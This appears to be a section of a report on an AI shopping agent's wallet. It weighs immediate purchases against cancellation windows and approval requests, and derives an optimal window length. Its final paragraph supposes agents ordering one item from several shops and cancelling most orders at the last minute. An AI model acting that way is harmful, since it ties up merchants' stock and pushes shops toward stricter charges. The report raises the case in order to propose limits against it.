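### Choosing between buying, waiting and asking

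These limits suggest using a window for some purchases and a question for others. The wallet could let the triggers choose between three responses:

| Response | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Buy at once | The order matches the request and no trigger fires | €55 of groceries from the usual shop |
| Buy after a window | A novelty or anomaly trigger fires, but the amount is small and the purchase can wait | €40 lamp from a new shop that passed the wallet's checks |
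| Ask and wait for an answer | The loss would be large or permanent, or there is a strong warning sign | €900 of gift cards, or a changed account number on the builder's invoice |

This would reduce the number of questions Ilse gets under the merchant rule from five a month. In the replay of her past purchases, a quarter of the orders from new merchants cost more than €50. If the wallet required her approval for those and used a cancellation window for the rest, she would get about one question and four notices a month. But a €38 order from a fake shop would then go through whenever she missed the notice, so the window should apply only to shops that pass the checks.

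The wallet can also use the waiting time to check the shop further. If it finds a problem, it can require Ilse to confirm the purchase, much as India's proposal lets a bank seek reconfirmation during the hour. The delay can then prevent a bad purchase even if she ignores the first notice.

The expected-loss rule can also separate the first two responses. If a €30 reorder has a 0.2% chance of being bad, the expected loss is €0.06. A ten-second glance at a notice costs her about that much at €20 an hour, so the agent may as well place the order without notifying her.

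### How long the window should be

A longer window gives Ilse more chance to see the notice but delays every purchase she wants. Suppose she eventually reads a share *m* of her notices, after an average of τ hours, and the chance that she has read one after *t* hours is

w(t) = m × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

If each hour of delay costs her *d*, the average cost of the window is

p × L × (1 − w(t)) + d × t

This is lowest when one more hour would save as much in bad purchases as it costs in delay, which gives

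t = τ × ln(m × p × L / (τ × d))

The lamp example assumes that *m* is 80%, τ is three hours and *d* is €0.05. If the purchase has a 5% chance of being bad, the best window is about seven hours. If the chance is 1%, the best window is a little over two hours, and below about 0.5% no window is worthwhile. All these inputs are guesses, but a wallet could measure *m* and τ by recording when customers open their notices.

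The formula also assumes that she is as likely to check her notices at 03:00 as at noon. If the agent finds the lamp at night, a seven-hour window might close before she has finished breakfast. Counting only her waking hours would fix this. She should also have a "Buy now" button so that she can skip the wait after reading the notice.

### Whether merchants would accept more cancellations

Merchants have no reason to object if the wallet waits before ordering, since they never see the orders that customers cancel. Late capture would affect them more, because it gives them more cancelled orders but could reduce returns.

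Suppose a shop makes €4 profit on the lamp, a cancellation before packing costs it €0.50, and a return costs it €8 in postage and handling. If Ilse cancels an order she would otherwise have returned, the shop saves €7.50. If she cancels one she would have kept, it loses €4.50. The shop therefore gains overall if more than three in eight cancellations replace a return. Clothes shops, which get many returns, would probably reach that share more easily than grocers.

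Shops might also accept a cancellation window more readily overnight than when it interrupts packing. In *Buyer Auto-Cancellation Window feature*, a discussion among Amazon sellers, one seller would welcome automatic cancellations between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m., to avoid waking up to frantic messages from buyers. During business hours, the seller has often started work on the order. This is weak evidence because it comes from only one seller.

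Agents could also abuse free cancellation. An agent might order the same monitor from four shops, keep looking for a better price, and cancel three orders at the last minute. Those three shops would each have held a monitor they could have sold to someone else. If many agents did this, shops would probably capture the money immediately or start charging for cancellations. To prevent that, a wallet could allow only one open order per requested item and limit how often an agent may cancel without Ilse's instruction.
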